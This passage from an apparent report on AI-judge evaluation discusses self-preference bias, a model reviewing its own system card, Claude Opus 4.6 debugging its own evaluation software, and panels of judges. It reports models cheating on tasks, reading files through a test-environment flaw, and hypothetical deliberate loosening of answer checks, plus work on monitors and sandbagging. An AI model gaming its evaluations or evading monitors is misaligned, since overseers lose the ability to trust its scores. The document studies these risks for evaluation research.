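A judge that ignores the author's name could still favour its own work for other reasons. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of naming the author with the effect of where the work appears in the conversation. They asked judges to rate how harmful pieces of insecure code were, from 0 to 10.

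In one set of prompts, the code appeared in a user message with a statement that the judge had written it, a statement that another model had, or no statement about its author. Each judge's average scores for these three versions were usually within 0.5 points of each other. In the other prompts, the same code appeared as the judge's own earlier turn in the conversation, and the judge had in fact written it. The judges rated the code as much less harmful in these prompts, even without a statement about its author.

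The small effect of naming the author agrees with Anthropic's result for Mythos 5.1. But the study also suggests that Anthropic tested for the bias where it tends to be weak. A judge could score close to zero on that test and still be far too lenient when it reviews something it did earlier in the same conversation.

The audit's judge reads sessions in which another model did the work, so the behaviour should not appear as the judge's own earlier turn. The result therefore does not show that the audit suffers from the larger bias. It matters more when a model has to assess a task it has just finished in the same conversation. The name test is the wrong way for a developer to decide whether a model can safely do that.

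Neither experiment settles whether Mythos 5 favours its successor because the two models reason in similar ways. Anthropic deliberately used transcripts from a small model so that a judge's familiarity with its own style would not affect the results. In the real audit, however, Mythos 5 judges a close relative, and the experiments on summaries and multiple-choice questions described earlier found that judges can favour their own answers even when they aren't told which model wrote them.

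A more relevant test would use transcripts from the audit itself. Mythos 5 and a judge from another developer could score sessions from Claude and from other companies' models, with the models' names removed, and experts could score a sample of the same sessions. If Mythos 5 was more lenient than the experts towards Claude but not the other models, the audit would need a correction. If it was equally lenient towards all the models, the problem would be its standards or its ability to spot bad behaviour.

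### Mythos 5 reviews the assessment

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review the written assessment of Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, and published the model's verdict in the system card. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already had a section called "Claude's review of this assessment".

Mythos 5 received a near-final draft of the section on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends. It also had access to many of Anthropic's internal discussion channels, including the vast majority of discussion about the assessment, and could send other AI agents to search for specific information. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with the internal record and say whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns.

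In its request, Anthropic told Mythos 5 not to disclose commercially sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the models, or publish claims that Anthropic could not support. Within those limits, Anthropic wrote that it preferred to be as transparent as possible. It also told Mythos 5 to avoid reading earlier reviews of this kind, so that they would not influence its opinion.

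Mythos 5 called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary". It wrote that the figures it had spot-checked matched the underlying data, including a comparison that staff had corrected after finding a bug in an evaluation. Its reservations were about what Anthropic had left out of the draft.

The most informative one concerned an incident during testing by an outside partner. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had used a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Mythos 5 pointed out that staff had grouped this incident with two other observations of similar behaviour, which the system card included only in broader totals. Anthropic replied that both observations came from outside partners and that it needed a third party's approval to describe them. It considered neither as concerning as the published incident, which it regarded as relatively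 mild.

Mythos 5 also noted that the list of blind spots left out some gaps that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that some behaviours are too rare to measure well in any feasible number of sessions, and it regards this as a permanent limit of behavioural testing. That is a fair point about a behaviour that appears in one session in 10,000, but it is a weaker reply to the complaint about coverage, because writing more scenarios for a serious behaviour could make it appear more often in testing.

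The remaining reservation was about an unfavourable result on sensitive content that could have been due to chance. Anthropic said it left the result out for that reason. With 50 qualities and 95% confidence intervals, two or three differences would appear by chance alone, so it makes sense not to discuss every one. But the system card does discuss other results within the margin of error, such as Mythos 5.1 scoring slightly below Mythos 5 on factual questions. A rule set in advance about which differences to mention would have been more convincing.

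Without the review, readers would not have known that staff had grouped two further observations with the published incident. Anthropic also published criticism that it could have kept private. These benefits don't depend on Mythos 5 being impartial, since Anthropic confirmed the main facts in its reply.

The favourable verdict is weaker evidence because Mythos 5 was reviewing an account of results it had helped to produce. It accurately described itself as "a different model from the ones this system card evaluates", but it had also been the judge and an investigator in the audit. If it had overlooked some kind of bad behaviour as a judge, that behaviour would be missing from the scores, the staff's discussion of them and the draft. The draft would then match the internal record, and the review would find nothing wrong.

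Even an impartial reviewer with the same instructions could only have said whether the draft matched what Anthropic's staff believed, not whether the new model was safe. Readers also cannot tell whether Mythos 5 left a concern out of its published summary because of the limits on disclosure.

Outside reviewers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined the June system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, and compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with reports from OpenAI and Google. The reviewers have no tie to the model, but they worked from published documents and could not discover an incident that all of those documents left out.

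Anthropic could test how reliable Mythos 5's reviews are by removing a known incident from one copy of a draft, exaggerating a result in another, and seeing how often Mythos 5 notices. A favourable verdict would be good evidence that the draft matches the internal record if Mythos 5 caught nine out of ten such changes, but little evidence if it caught only three. Giving the same altered drafts to another company's model would also show whether Mythos 5 overlooks more when the omission makes a Claude model look good.

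## Claude Opus 4.6 debugging its own evaluations

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. In the model's system card, Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

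Anthropic did not consider this risk significant with Opus 4.6 because it thought models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. It was less comfortable about the future, writing that as models become more capable and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. In the disclosure, Anthropic promised mitigations but named none, and it did not say which tests Opus 4.6 had worked on or whether any score had changed.

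### How a score can change while the questions stay the same

Test software limits how long a model may work, extracts the answer from its output, and handles failed runs. Suppose the chatbot in the lease test can answer 140 of the 200 questions correctly, which should give it a score of 70%. If a time limit cuts it off on 10 of those 140, its score falls to 65%. If the software also accepts "B" but not "option B", and the chatbot used the longer form for 8 of the other 130, its score falls to 61%.

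Excluding failed runs raises the score instead. Suppose the time limit and the answer format cause no trouble, but 20 of the chatbot's 60 misses were crashes. If the software leaves those out, the chatbot gets 140 out of 180, or 78%. The same chatbot can therefore score anywhere from 61% to 78% on the same questions.

Default settings can matter as much, as Opus 4.6's own results show. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Opus 4.6 has an effort setting that controls how much it reasons, and it scored 65.4% at the highest setting and 55.1% at the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% when Anthropic ran it with the same software as Opus 4.6, and 64.7% with OpenAI's own software. At its highest effort setting, Opus 4.6 therefore led by about 8 points or by less than 1, depending on which software GPT-5.2-Codex used.

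The effort setting can also change how models rank. On MCP-Atlas, a test of how well models use software tools, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at the highest effort, behind GPT-5.2 (60.6%) and its predecessor Opus 4.5 (62.3%). At the second-highest effort, it scored 62.7%, ahead of both. Anthropic put the lower score in its main table and the higher one in a footnote. It also used the stronger result for OpenAI's model on Terminal-Bench. Neither choice seems intended to favor Opus 4.6.

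The software around a model can also affect judgments about how dangerous it is. In a test of speeding up computer code, Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with experimental supporting software but less than half that with standard software, so it passed the 300-fold threshold only with the experimental software.

Tests often have faults even when nobody has a reason to introduce them. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some instructions were too specific, some checks were too loose, and changes in outside software had altered some environments after release. Repairing the tasks raised the scores of 19 AI agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking.

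That result is reassuring about repairs that apply to every model, but a developer debugging its own model's results may repair only the faults that affect that model. Suppose two chatbots should both score 70%, but each loses one point to each of five faults specific to how it writes answers. The developer finds and fixes four of the faults affecting its own chatbot and one affecting its competitor's. Although every repair is correct, the scores are now 69% and 66%.

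Time limits are easier to get right. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers gave the tasks far more time and computing power than the tasks needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. This reduced timeouts and errors compared with version 3.0.

Analysing results involves similar choices. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after an improved detection program flagged answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Where one model had worked alone, Anthropic marked the 3 flagged answers wrong. Where several had worked together, it blocked the leaked answers and reran the 11 flagged questions, and 8 of the new answers were correct. The reruns lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by nearly 0.9 points. Both methods are defensible, and a model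 that analyses its own results may be the one suggesting which to use.

Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that Gray Swan runs had been mislabelled. Because of a single setting, thinking was on in both sets of runs being compared, so the results could not show whether thinking makes Claude models easier or harder to attack. There is no sign that Gray Swan or any model intended the error.

### Bug, misunderstood fix or deliberate influence

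If Opus 4.6 repaired a test and the resulting score was wrong, the cause could be an ordinary bug, a change that the team approved without understanding it, or an attempt by the model to influence the result. The wrong score would look the same in each case, so investigators would need other evidence:

| Cause | Example in the lease test | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | An engineer enters the time limit in minutes where the software expects seconds | The fault affects other models too, and similar faults lower scores as often as they raise them |
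| Misunderstood fix | The team asks the chatbot to stop the crashes, and it makes the software skip any question that crashes | The chatbot described the change accurately, but the engineer who approved it cannot say how it affects the score |
| Deliberate influence | The chatbot loosens the answer check for its own answers and calls the change "tidying up" | The chatbot makes such changes mainly when the score is its own, and its descriptions hide what they do |

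A series of changes that all raise the model's score would not prove deliberate influence. Teams look hardest for faults after a disappointing score, so even honest fixes tend to raise scores.

A controlled experiment would give better evidence of favouritism. Anthropic could give Opus 4.6 copies of a test program with planted faults, half of which raise the score and half of which lower it. It could tell the model in some sessions that the program tests Opus 4.6, and in others that it tests a competitor. If the model repaired 80% of both kinds of fault in every session, it would show no favouritism. If it repaired only 40% of the score-raising faults when the score was its own, it would be biased. That bias could still be unplanned, like the self-preference of a model judging its own output. Misleading descriptions of the changes would be stronger evidence of intent.

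In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, published four days after the first corrections to the system card, Anthropic said again that it had seen no evidence of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). It also reported seeing no strategic attempts to tamper with safety testing in a way that would affect its decisions about safeguards. Researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They saw no warning signs that the Claude models used as graders had tampered with scores.

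Reading transcripts is a good way to check a grader, but it could miss a fault in the software that adds up the grades. Finding that kind of fault requires reading the code. Anthropic has people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, and at the time Opus 4.5 also checked many proposed changes for mismatches between their stated purpose and their actual effect. That check suits this problem, but these reviews cover research code less consistently, and a hurried repair to a test could be research code. Most employees also let Claude Code make edits without approving each one, although they often skim the results. Misunderstood fixes, which require no bad intent, are therefore a more plausible worry than sabotage.

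### The circularity objection

Critics focused on Anthropic's statement that it had found no evidence of dangerous goals. If Opus 4.6 had such goals and could alter its tests, it might have altered the ones that would have revealed them. Anthropic should then expect to find no evidence whether or not the model was safe. One critic therefore called the defence circular, in an analysis drafted and checked with the help of four models, including Opus 4.6.

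Mowshowitz complained more broadly in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of the system card was Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and said that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. He also quoted Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". Staff spent dozens of hours reading transcripts, so "little or no" seems too strong for the most important tests. It may be fair for other tests, since Anthropic acknowledged that staff had read only a handful of transcripts from one model-graded test.

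A simple calculation shows how much the objection takes away. Let *p* be the probability that a model has dangerous goals, judged before the assessment, and *d* the chance that the assessment would reveal them if they existed. If a safe model always gets a clean result, then:

probability of dangerous goals after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p*, the starting estimate of the probability that the model has dangerous goals, is 1%. If an assessment would catch such goals 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.1%. If the model's influence over its tests cuts the detection rate to 20%, a clean result lowers it only to 0.8%. If the detection rate falls to zero, the probability stays at 1%, and the conclusion depends entirely on the starting estimate.

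Anthropic bases that starting estimate on its training practices. The company argued that Opus 4.5, a similar model, had been widely used without signs of dangerous goals. It also argued that its training tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking power, and that its researchers had found it hard to produce a consistently or subtly misaligned model even when they tried. Opus 4.6 could not have created any of this evidence by editing test software, so the circularity objection mostly doesn't apply here.

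But other Claude models contributed to it. To support the claim about narrow tasks, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 examine the code of every training environment and score it from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to reshape the wider world. The scan failed to run on a small minority of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. The scores could also be low if Opus 4.5 failed to recognize such incentives.

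The assessment also depends on earlier models. Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and older models, not Opus 4.6, as the judges and investigators in its behavioural audit. It trusted them mainly because people had checked their work, and partly because Opus 4.5 had behaved well in real use. An error in assessing one generation can therefore affect the assessment of the next.

Anthropic also had some evidence about the detection rate from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave older Claude models odd or harmful habits and checked whether the audit would notice. In one experiment, it caught 7 of 10 without human help. In another, it rated all four subtly misaligned models as worse than comparable ones. These experiments answer part of the circularity objection well, because the researchers knew what the audit should find. But the models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and the experiments didn't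 test whether the audit would still work after the model being tested had repaired the audit's software.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic's test software

Some of Opus 4.6's results came from organisations that ran the tests themselves. It scored highest on a finance benchmark run by the testing company Vals AI. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it first on professional tasks, with an expected win rate of about 70% against GPT-5.2. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on private sets of visual puzzles. These results make it unlikely that faulty repairs to Anthropic's evaluations account for the model's strong performance in general, but they provide very little evidence about its goals.

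There was much less outside evidence on alignment when Anthropic released the model. In the second part of his review, Mowshowitz noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early snapshot for three working days. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment because Opus 4.6 so often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo would have needed more time to reach a conclusion. The institute found the model much less likely than Opus 4.5 to refuse to help with safety research or to undermine it, but three days is too short to rule out much.

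Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, because most of the company's automated tests for this had become too easy for the model. Three employees initially said that this would probably be possible within three months, with better supporting software, and two said that it already was. All five changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had a reason to follow up, since their original answers were inconsistent in places. The survey avoided the model's possible influence on the result, but it introduced a more familiar conflict of interest, because employees were judging their employer's product just before its release.

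### METR agrees about the risk but not about the assessment

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to confidential material when it examined Anthropic's argument. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by misaligned actions of Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also agreed with three of Anthropic's four main claims, including the one about training practices, but was uncertain about the remaining claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

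METR's uncertainty came partly from misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. It cautioned that part of the difference may come from the testing, because it had used different infrastructure for the two models and had not looked for cheating in the same way. In another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a task is far less serious than hiding a dangerous goal, but it made METR suspect the assessment had missed other things.

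Its other concern was Anthropic's reliance on synthetic evaluations, artificial scenarios that models help to generate. In one set, Anthropic tested whether a Claude model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning, though Opus 4.5 did most of the grading. METR expected models to recognise such scenarios as artificial. Even if the software works perfectly, good behaviour in these tests is weak evidence unless researchers also know how often a model recognises a test and how it behaves when it recognises one.

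Despite these doubts, METR accepted that the overall risk was low because it had other evidence. It agreed that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans, and the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR wrote that it would have been less confident without that record of public use. The record comes from outside the process the critics questioned, but it was not available when Anthropic decided to release the model.

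The review also revealed a faulty experiment. Anthropic told METR privately that a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden side task had methodological problems, and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. The error made the model look more dangerous, which would be unexpected if the model were trying to protect its reputation. Afterwards, METR was slightly less worried about that ability but thought undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments were slightly more likely.

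Another fault was that the scan of training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic had people check that these did not look more worrying than the rest, which removed most of METR's concern. METR still recommended that Anthropic use several different models for reviews this important, ideally with people verifying the results. It also recommended trying to defeat the company's review processes, including code review, to see what they miss.

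### What became of the promised mitigations

Anthropic has since described several measures that could help, but they cover more than repairs to test software. The *Sabotage Risk Report* listed circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One was a critical safety research function in which models did all or nearly all the important work and no expert routinely reviewed that work closely enough to notice serious problems. Such a situation could be a sign that staff had lost track of their evaluation code, but Anthropic did not define "nearly all" or explain how it would measure the quality of review.

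Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, assessed Claude Mythos Preview's risks and covered attempts to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of models. Three days later, Anthropic clarified that these attempts had targeted one key component, not the full system. Mythos 5's review of the September assessment could catch a copying error or an omission, but not a faulty time limit, because the data behind the figures would contain the same fault.

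The August 2026 Risk Report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the report's threat model excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes by AI systems. In February, Anthropic had explicitly included innocent mistakes and cases where a model inadvertently alters the results of safety research. The narrower definition simplifies the argument about misalignment, but it leaves out bugs and misunderstood fixes, which are the more likely ways for a model to damage its own evaluation.

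The incidents behind the higher estimate also show how long a fault in evaluation infrastructure can last. Mowshowitz wrote that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that three of the incidents involved breaking into real websites. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar dated the earliest incident to April 2026 and said it had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

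The letter argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is hard to prove, but a three-month delay is poor evidence for the monitoring Anthropic had promised in February. A wrong time limit or a lenient answer check would be harder to notice than a break-in, because it would affect nobody outside the company until someone relied on the score.

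## Panels of judges from several developers

METR's advice to use several different models for important reviews resembles a method researchers had already tried for ordinary scoring. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller ones from different developers. If the judges have different preferences and make different mistakes, the others should usually outvote a judge whose score is skewed by either.

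### Three small judges against GPT-4

The panel consisted of Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. On factual questions, each judge saw a reference answer and marked a response right or wrong, and the majority decided. On 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, the judges rated each response against one from GPT-4, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

To measure agreement with people on the factual questions, they used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

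| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three tests, but it never beat its best member by more than 0.014, and Haiku alone did better on HotpotQA. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to its instructions, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. The table therefore shows more clearly that small judges can check answers against a reference than that voting adds much. Voting helped more on the Arena prompts, where the panel's ranking of models correlated at 0.917 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.883 for its best members and 0.817 for GPT-4.

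Together, the three small judges cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, so the panel was seven to eight times cheaper. The saving came from using small models. A panel of three frontier models would cost about three times as much as a single one.

The panel also reduced self-preference. On one set of multi-step questions, each model that served as a judge scored itself more generously than the other judges did. A judge can distort a ranking when its error varies from model to model. The standard deviation of that error was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. As with *Silencer*'s pooled tests, averaging reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. If one of three judges gives its own model 6 extra points, the model still gains 2. Cohere had ties here too. It employed the researchers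 and the human annotators and made one of the judges, although the annotators saw the answers without the models' names.

### What three votes are worth

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 10% of the answers in the lease test. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong about the same answer is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority is then wrong on only 2.8% of answers. Now suppose that all three judges share half of each judge's errors. They are wrong together on 5% of answers, and no vote can correct those. On the remaining 95%, each still errs 5.3% of the time, and two or more coincide often enough to add another 0.8 points. The total is about 5.8%. Adding judges helps only with the errors they do not share:

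| Share of each judge's errors common to all | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

A common way to express the loss is the effective number of votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

When the judges share half their errors, *r* is about 0.47, and three judges are worth about 1.5 independent ones.

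*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes. On the main test, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Its best member scored 71.8%, and on the other two tests the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

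Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. Choosing one judge per family lowered the panel's value on the main test from 2.2 votes to 1.9. The two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers.

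Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs. Their average accuracy was 92%. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. On 300 pairs that tested safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, below the judges' average of 71%.

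Shared errors can also make a small difference between two models look conclusive. When ten judges vote on 100 pairs, their 1,000 votes amount to fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. In up to 28% of the study's simulated comparisons, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when each pair counted once.

### Judges favour models that make similar mistakes

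Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured similarity beyond what accuracy predicts:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

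Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer, based on the probability each assigns to every option. It counts different wrong answers as disagreement. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models, as accurate as these two, would give the same answer if their wrong answers were spread evenly. In a lease test with four options per question, two chatbots that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.39. A similarity of 0 would mean that they agree only as often as expected from their accuracy.

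Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Some of that was deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen had scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

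The judges had no answer key, so shared mistakes could explain this favouritism. In that case, using another developer's judge would help only if it made different mistakes. The experiment cannot prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Goel and colleagues point out that testing this would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and nobody has established its cause. The recent frontier results fit the trend. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more correlated than those of five small open models (0.56 against 0.20).

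Even a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring model. Some of these errors may have come from conventions that the human raters followed but had never written down. If so, a clearer rubric would help more than another judge.

### Giving some judges more weight

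A panel could give more weight to its better judges. Without human labels, the usual clue to a judge's quality is agreement with the other judges. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to adjust ten judges' ratings towards the group's consensus. Before the adjustment, judges' scores for their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average from the other judges. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. On 100 prompts with human verdicts, the average correlation with those verdicts rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

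Relying on agreement also rewards a bias that most judges share. If three judges prefer long answers and a fourth does not, the fourth will look unreliable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a majority bias. *AGORA* (2026), which also learns each judge's reliability from the judges alone, has the same limitation.

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) addresses this by changing superficial features such as length or formatting, checking whether the verdicts change, and then reducing the influence of those features on the combined score. This lowered the average error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. The method can correct only for features that someone has thought to vary, so a shared misunderstanding of tenancy law would be hard to find that way.

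With some human labels, an evaluator can weight judges by accuracy instead. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses a rule that amounts to:

weight = ln((correct verdicts + 1) ÷ (wrong verdicts + 1))

A judge that is right on 90 of 100 labelled answers gets a weight of 2.1, while one that is right on 60 gets 0.4, so the better judge can outvote five of the weaker ones. But this weighting assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so if two judges have the same blind spot, their shared mistakes still count twice. When Kohli tried weighting by accuracy, the panel's score on the main test rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

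Choosing different judges may help more than adding judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth only about two votes. They then took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The best swaps replaced judges ranked in the top six for accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. These swaps made the panels' errors more varied, but raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

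*DistressBench* chose its panel similarly, by testing all 455 possible trios from a pool of judges against clinicians' verdicts on 75 tasks. The winning trio was Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, although Maverick ranked last of the 25 models at supporting people in crisis. A model can evidently be poor at a task and still be useful for checking responses against clear criteria that clinicians have written. The trio's average kappa with individual clinicians was 0.73, above the clinicians' 0.64 with one another. Picking the best of 455 trios could have inflated the trio's figure, but it was still 0.73 on tasks held out from the selection.

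### Alternatives to a simple vote

| Arrangement | Bias it removes | Bias that remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single judge from another developer | The tested model's preference for its own answers | Shared mistakes, similar style and hidden ties through training data | One judge per answer |
| A panel that excludes each model's relatives | Direct favouritism towards a judge's own family | Mistakes shared across developers, and differences in leniency unless corrected | Several judges, with fewer votes for some models |
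| Calibration on a human-labelled sample | The judge's average error for each model, whatever its cause | The labellers' own biases, sampling error and wrong verdicts on individual answers | Expert labels for every model tested |

A single outside judge is enough when an evaluator tests one model, but a ranking may include models from the judge's own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour such models, using four families of open models. No judge saw its own answers. The study compared how much support the same answers received from different judges, so that better answers would not be mistaken for favouritism. All four families got more support from their own judges, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges could also predict text from their own family more easily, which accounted statistically for much of the effect, consistent with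 the low-perplexity explanation.

When one judge on a panel was related to one of the two competitors, the result differed from that of a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Family bias cannot explain all of these differences, because the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the two answers swapped places.

Excluding relatives addresses family bias, but then different judges score different models. Suppose judge A gives an average of 80 points, B gives 74 and C gives 70, and all the tested models are equally good. A's relative averages 72 from B and C, while C's relative averages 77 from A and B, so the exclusion creates a 5-point gap between equal models. Subtracting each judge's average from its scores before combining them fixes this, provided every judge has scored a common set of answers. Exclusion may also discard useful scores, since *Play Favorites* found no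 family preference in Llama or Mistral judges.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) kept judges related to the models being evaluated, but used the lower of two scores, one from GPT-5.4 and one from Gemini 3.1, so that neither judge could raise a score by itself. On one measure, GPT-5.4 gave its own work 0.73 while Gemini gave it 0.67, and Gemini gave its own work 0.90 while GPT-5.4 gave it 0.85. Both gave Claude 0.77. Both judges produced the same ranking, but taking the lower score lets a judge that is too harsh on a competitor lower that competitor's score by itself.

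### Correcting a judge with human labels

Calibration accepts that the judge is biased and estimates by how much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a method that combines many cheap verdicts with a few human ones:

corrected score = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers

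Suppose the lease test grows to 2,000 questions and the judge passes 78% of the unlabelled answers. A lawyer grades a random sample of 100 answers and passes 72 of them, while the judge passes 80 of the same 100. The correction is −8 points, so the chatbot's estimated score is 70%. The evaluator has to measure the correction separately for each model. If the judge overrates its own family by 8 points and a competitor by 2, applying the same correction to both would leave the 6-point advantage in place.

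As with HealthBench's official grader, a high overall agreement rate does not rule out bias. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with experts on 90% of answers could reverse the ranking of two models almost 20 points apart, and leading models often differ by only a point or two.

The labels are the main expense. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) needed more than 10,000 scores for ten models' work on 300 patient records, too many for experts to provide. It used a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, calibrated on 300 scores from expert panels. The AI judges were consistently stricter than the experts, and 300 scores are plenty to correct that. But dividing them among the ten models would leave only about 30 each, probably too few to detect a small preference for one of them.

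Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of this kind can cut the number of human labels by more than half. Measuring a score near 70% to within 3 points either way takes about 900 labels, so even the best correction would need about 450. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when a leading model judged much weaker ones.

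### When the best judge is the model being tested

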